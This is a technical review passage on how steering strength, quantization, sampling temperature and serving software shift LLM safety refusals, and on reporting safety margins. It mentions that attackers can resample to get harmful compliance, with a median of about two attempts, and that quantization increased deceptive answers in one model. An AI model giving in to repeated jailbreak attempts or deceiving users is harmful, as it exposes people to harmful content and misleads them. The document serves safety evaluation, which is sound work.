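The operating window is the range of doses over which the model meets every stated requirement, for safety and for capability. The margin is the distance from the chosen dose *d* to the nearest edge of the window:

$$\text{margin} = \min(d - d_{\text{low}},\; d_{\text{high}} - d).$$

The next table shows invented refusal rates, in percent, for two models. The developer requires at least 80% and chooses dose 3 for both.

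| Dose | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 72 | 80 | 86 | 88 | 87 | 84 | 76 |
| Model B | 70 | 74 | 80 | 88 | 62 | 30 | 10 |

Both models refuse 88% at dose 3. Linear interpolation between the readings gives A a window from 1 to 5.5 and B a window from 2 to about 3.3. The margin, measured from dose 3 to the nearest edge of the window, is 2 for A and about 0.3 for B. If a different build shifted both curves left by 0.5, each model would behave at dose 3 as it used to at 3.5. A would refuse 87.5% and still pass, but B would refuse 75% and fail. B would fail by much more if its refusal rate fell as sharply as it does at the edge of a safety basin.

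Each extra requirement can only narrow the window. If both models refuse too many harmless requests beyond dose 4, A's window ends at 4 and its margin shrinks to 1, while B's stays the same.

A common way to choose the dose tends to leave little margin. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) defines the operating point as the feasible steering strength with the largest gain in the target behavior. If the behavior keeps growing until capability falls below its limit, this rule selects the last strength before the limit. The model then scores well, but a slight shift can push it out of the feasible range.

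With two settings, the safe window becomes a region, and margins measured one setting at a time can overstate how far both can move together. Suppose a model is safe as long as two doses add up to no more than 1, and the developer sets both to 0.4. Either dose could rise by 0.2 if the other stayed fixed, but raising both by 0.15 makes the model unsafe.

### Nine models, three precisions and six temperatures

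Researchers can detect such combined effects only by varying the settings together, in a factorial experiment. *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) tests nine chat models from six families this way, at three precisions (16-bit, 8-bit with GPTQ and 4-bit with AWQ) and six sampling temperatures from 0 to 1. A panel of six models judged about 322,000 replies from 161 configurations, or roughly 2,000 per configuration.

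At 4 bits, attack success stayed the same or fell in seven of the nine models. Prasad and Pal single out one of the two exceptions, SmolLM3-3B, which was the least safe model before quantization and whose attack success rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. This is good evidence that standard quantization is often harmless. It is weaker evidence that 4-bit rounding makes models safer, because if each model were equally likely to move either way, at least seven of nine would avoid a rise about 9% of the time.

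To see whether two settings amplify each other, one can compare the four corners of the experiment. With *A* for attack success, the interaction is

$$I = A_{\text{4-bit, hot}} - A_{\text{4-bit, cold}} - A_{\text{16-bit, hot}} + A_{\text{16-bit, cold}}.$$

Suppose attack success is 10% at 16 bits and temperature 0, 14% after quantization alone, and 13% after raising the temperature alone. If the effects add, both changes together give 17%. A result of 22% would mean the effects amplify each other (*I* = +5 points), and 15% would mean they overlap (*I* = −2 points).

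Prasad and Pal's index of compounding ranged from −0.195 to +0.045 and mostly indicated overlap, so the two settings did not systematically amplify each other. Some overlap is unsurprising, since an attack that already works because of one change can't succeed a second time because of the other.

These results seem hard to reconcile with those of Kadadekar, who found large losses of refusal in seven of eleven AWQ and GPTQ builds. The worst losses, of 55 to 68 points, were in two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and phi-2, but Mistral-7B also lost 16 points with AWQ and 12 with GPTQ. The choice of measure may explain part of the difference, because a model can stop refusing without giving a harmful answer. The models and builds also differed. Quantization can be harmless in most builds and still very harmful in some, so developers need to know which is true of their build.

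### The same prompt, run twenty times

Temperature affected consistency more than it affected average safety. In the most vulnerable models, Prasad and Pal's measure of how often decisions changed reached 53.0% at temperature 1, even where average attack success changed only modestly.

Raising the temperature can make refusals less consistent without changing the average refusal rate. At temperature 0 a model always picks its most likely token. At a higher temperature *T* it picks token *z* with a probability proportional to *p*(*z*)<sup>1/*T*</sup>, where *p*(*z*) is the token's probability at temperature 1. Suppose the first token decides whether the model refuses, and the probability of refusal at temperature 1 is 0.7 for one prompt and 0.3 for another. At temperature 0 the model always refuses the first prompt and always answers the second. At temperature 1 it still refuses half the time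 on average, but two runs on the same prompt have different outcomes 42% of the time.

*The Instability of Safety* ran four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful prompts, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge labeled each reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Across the 20 runs, between 18% and 28% of prompts received more than one label, depending on the model. The average over the four models was 24.9%, but not all of these prompts switched between refusal and full compliance. The average fell to 17.8% when partial answers counted as compliance and to 11.4% when they counted as refusals.

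The next table shows the percentage of prompts whose label changed across the five seeds at each temperature.

| Temperature | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 9.2 | 12.0 |
| 0.3 | 9.9 | 12.7 | 15.4 | 17.6 |
| 0.7 | 11.3 | 17.2 | 20.1 | 18.6 |
| 1.0 | 12.6 | 23.6 | 22.8 | 18.4 |

At temperature 0, at least 9 of Qwen2.5's 81 changes came from the judge giving different labels to identical text. The changes also clustered in requests whose harmfulness is debatable. Under a stricter definition, which counts a request as unstable if fewer than 16 of the 20 labels agree, 89% of copyright requests were unstable but no self-harm requests were.

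These percentages depend heavily on the number of runs. A prompt that a model answers 5% of the time has a 23% chance of producing at least one answer in five runs and a 64% chance in twenty. The 53.0% from Prasad and Pal is therefore not directly comparable with the 18–28% here.

The average refusal rate is more stable than the labels of individual prompts. If 10% of the 876 prompts each had a 50% chance of being refused, the number of refusals would vary between runs with a standard deviation of about 5, or half a percentage point. A developer can therefore measure the curve fairly well with one reply per prompt, if the prompts are numerous and independent. But an attacker can retry. In 454 of the 3,504 combinations of prompt and model, at least one of the 20 replies complied fully, and the median expected number of attempts needed was two. A safety requirement should therefore state how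 many attempts it allows.

Raising the temperature doesn't always increase harm. Fraser and colleagues tested their original and fine-tuned models at temperatures 0 and 0.7. Average harmfulness was always higher at 0.7 for the Llama-based models, but temperature had no visible effect on the Mistral-based ones. *The Instability of Safety* recorded its lowest rate of full compliance, 3.0%, at temperature 1, possibly because the replies were less coherent.

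### Why a steering strength doesn't transfer

Adding a steering vector of length 20 changes an activation of length 75 by 27% of its length, but changes one of length 188 by only 11%. Activation lengths can differ this much within a single network. In *Angular Steering* (2025), activation length grew exponentially with depth in every model tested, and the pattern differed even between models of the same family.

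The usual remedy is to express strength as a fraction *c* of the activation's length:

$$h' = h + c\,\|h\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}.$$

When strength is measured relative to activation length, a strength of 0.2 adds a vector one-fifth as long as the activation. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) uses this scale to compare models of different sizes, since larger models have longer activations. It matters whether the length is an average for the layer or the current token's own. Aparin and Gaintseva found that lengths vary much more from prompt to prompt in Gemma than in Llama or Qwen, so a layer average is a poorer guide in Gemma.

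Dividing by activation size makes the units comparable, but the best strength still varies. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) tested relative strengths from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. For truthfulness, the best strength of a plain difference-of-means vector was 0.7 in Llama-3.1-8B, 0.6 in Qwen3-8B and 0.4 in Gemma-2-9B. With the paper's own kind of vector, Gemma's best strength was 0.4 on one part of the test data and 0.8 on the other. The curve may be flat between those values, in which case the choice hardly matters, but we can't tell from these two numbers alone.

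*Look Before You Steer* (2026) describes a more serious failure. When the researchers moved from layer 22 to layer 24 of a 2-billion-parameter model, the same coefficients applied about 2.5 times as much force, and the text became incoherent. The paper attributes this to longer activations, about 188 at layer 24 compared with 75 at layer 22. But its description implies that the method multiplies each coefficient by the activation length. If so, the steering was equally strong relative to the activations at both layers, and the later layer was more fragile.

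Another possible unit is the length of the difference between the two averages that define the vector. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) chose this unit because the activations had lengths of 244 to 391, while the differences had lengths of only 33 to 59. A strength of 1 on the activation scale would have been about seven times as large as any contrast in the data. That is a good reason not to start at 1 on that scale, but a strength of about 0.14 there would have been the same intervention as a strength of 1 on the difference scale. Researchers therefore still need to sweep the strength, whichever unit they use.

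The number of steered tokens also changes the dose. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, derived the strength β at which steering one token *j* approximates steering a whole set *S* of tokens at strength λ, as measured by the output of one attention head:

$$\beta = \lambda\,\frac{\sum_{i \in S} a_i}{a_j},$$

where *a*<sub>*i*</sub> is the attention that token *i* receives. If 128 tokens receive equal attention, steering all of them at 0.1 corresponds to steering one at 12.8. In their test on OLMo 3 7B, the predicted strength gave the closest match of those they tried. A matching attention output doesn't guarantee matching behavior, because repeated steering also changes everything computed afterward.

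### Strength that adapts to the prompt

A fixed steering strength is a compromise, because in theory the peak differs from prompt to prompt. Adaptive methods adjust the strength to the current activation. They use a measurable quantity that should indicate how much steering a prompt needs, but they don't locate the peak.

Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, use two such quantities. The first is how closely the activation already points in the desired direction. If θ is the angle between them, the method multiplies the strength by

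$$s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{2\kappa\cos\theta}}.$$

With κ = 5, an activation with cos θ = −0.2 gets 88% of the full strength, one with cos θ = 0 gets 50%, and one with cos θ = 0.2 gets 12%. The second quantity is how much the prompt resembles the examples used to fit the method. Steering weakens as this resemblance decreases, and it stops completely for the least similar prompts.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the method raised a combined score for truthful and informative answers from 43.0% to 68.1%, compared with 61.0% for a fixed difference-of-means vector. It also reduced toxicity by 41% to 54% across four models. When Dalili and colleagues fitted it to truthfulness, scores on math and general knowledge stayed close to those of the unsteered models. They did not test refusal. The method switches off for unfamiliar prompts, which protects ordinary abilities but could be a weakness if it were used for refusal,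 since a new kind of jailbreak is likely to be unfamiliar. It also has several settings, including κ, each with its own operating window.

Zhu and Zhu did test safety, using OLMo 3 7B. They compared steering only the first one or five tokens with constant steering, two schedules that weaken steering over time, and two adaptive methods. For each length of steering, they chose the strength that gave the most control while keeping at least 80% of the model's capability score. Brief steering kept much of the gain in safety and usually preserved more capability. The adaptive methods sometimes achieved more control but did not consistently improve both control and capability. In the tests of steering length, Zhu and Zhu tried only strengths of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10, which are much too far apart to locate the edges of a window.

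Normalization therefore makes doses easier to compare, and adaptive strength has improved scores on some tasks. Neither result establishes that the window around the chosen setting is wider.

### Do published tests cover the version people run?

Outside researchers have published many safety tests of compressed models, some of them on models close to those people run. Kaya built 3-billion-parameter models with two popular tools for running models locally. The next table shows the change in compliance from the 16-bit original, in percentage points, for the two shifts described earlier, Qwen2.5-3B under a forced start and Llama-3.2-3B on jailbreak prompts.

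| Build | Bits per weight | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 8.50 | +0.7 | −1.3 |
| Default 4-bit | 4.50 | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| AWQ | 4.50 | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| GPTQ | 4.50 | build failed | −5.2 |
| MXFP4 (4-bit floating point) | 4.25 | −0.7 | −16.0 |
| Q4_K_M | 5.00 | −1.2 | +2.5 |

All rows but the first are for 4-bit models, yet the change in Llama's compliance ranges from −16.0 to +2.5 points. A safety test of one 4-bit Llama is therefore weak evidence about another. Kaya recommends using 8 bits where memory allows, because no 8-bit build shifted significantly after correction for multiple tests. Otherwise, Kaya recommends testing each build against its original model.

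Even these tests differ from real use. Kaya measured the shifts in the table by taking the most likely token at every step, whereas deployed models usually sample. Kaya also did not test builds from developers' own compression pipelines. Xu and colleagues report that serving software now rounds the attention cache by default in production, so a model may run in a perturbed state even when its weights are unchanged. The bit width at which refusal collapses varies from model to model, and Xu and colleagues offer a 35-minute audit to check a particular deployment.

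The serving software may matter as well. Chimeraforge's *Technical Report 137*, a self-published analysis of 74,254 samples, attributes 57% of the total loss of safety to quantization, 41% to the choice of serving software and 2% to handling many requests at once. Those shares depend on which settings the analysis included, and a set with more 2-bit builds would give quantization a larger share. The analysis also failed to show that any two serving programs had safety scores within 3 points of each other. That doesn't show that the programs differ, and Kaya found no significant difference between two programs running the same 16-bit models.

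Behaviors other than refusal also need checking. In Qwen3-4B, Agnihotri and colleagues found that plain 4-bit rounding significantly increased deceptive answers while the model still followed instructions well. They conclude that deception, refusal and instruction-following degrade independently, so a margin for one doesn't apply to the others.

A quick screen could help a developer decide which builds to test fully. Kadadekar's screen measures how much the wording of a model's refusals has drifted, for instance whether they still open with the same phrase. It flagged all ten builds where refusal had fallen sharply without a matching loss of quality, and left 23 of 45 builds in a low-risk group. But Kadadekar set the cutoff on those same builds. The screen also needs the model's replies to harmful requests, and labeling those replies directly takes little extra effort.

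### What to report instead of one score

Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, point out that most studies compare the full-precision model with a single quantized version, so they can't distinguish a gradual decline from a threshold. A safety report with one score has the same problem. Safety reports should show the whole curve, with refusals of harmful requests, refusals of harmless requests and incoherent replies at every dose. They should also state the requirements, the window in which the model meets them all, and the margin.

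For model B in the invented example, such a report would include the 88% refusal rate on harmful requests at dose 3 and the range of doses that meets the 80% requirement, from 2 to about 3.3. With 400 independent prompts per dose, the 95% interval for the upper edge of that range is roughly 3.2 to 3.4. Dose 3 is only 0.2 below the low end of that interval, so a reader could see that model B has far less room for error than model A.

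Bit widths and named builds don't form a continuous scale, so their margin is a list of results at neighboring settings. A report might list a model as passing at 8 and 5 bits and failing at 4 with one quantization tool. It should not extend that result to another tool's 5-bit build.

The report also has to list the settings that its results depend on, since changing any of them calls for a retest:

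- the exact build, including the quantization tool and its calibration data
- the precision of the attention cache, and the serving software
- the sampling temperature, and the number of attempts per request
- for steering, the vector, the layer, the unit of strength and the tokens steered
- the system prompt, and any further fine-tuning

The developer also needs to retest when new kinds of jailbreak appear, even if the model hasn't changed, because the curve depends on the prompts. For a small change, the developer can start by testing the chosen dose and one dose near each edge of the window. If any of the three results has changed by more than chance would explain, the old window no longer applies and the developer needs to repeat the full sweep.
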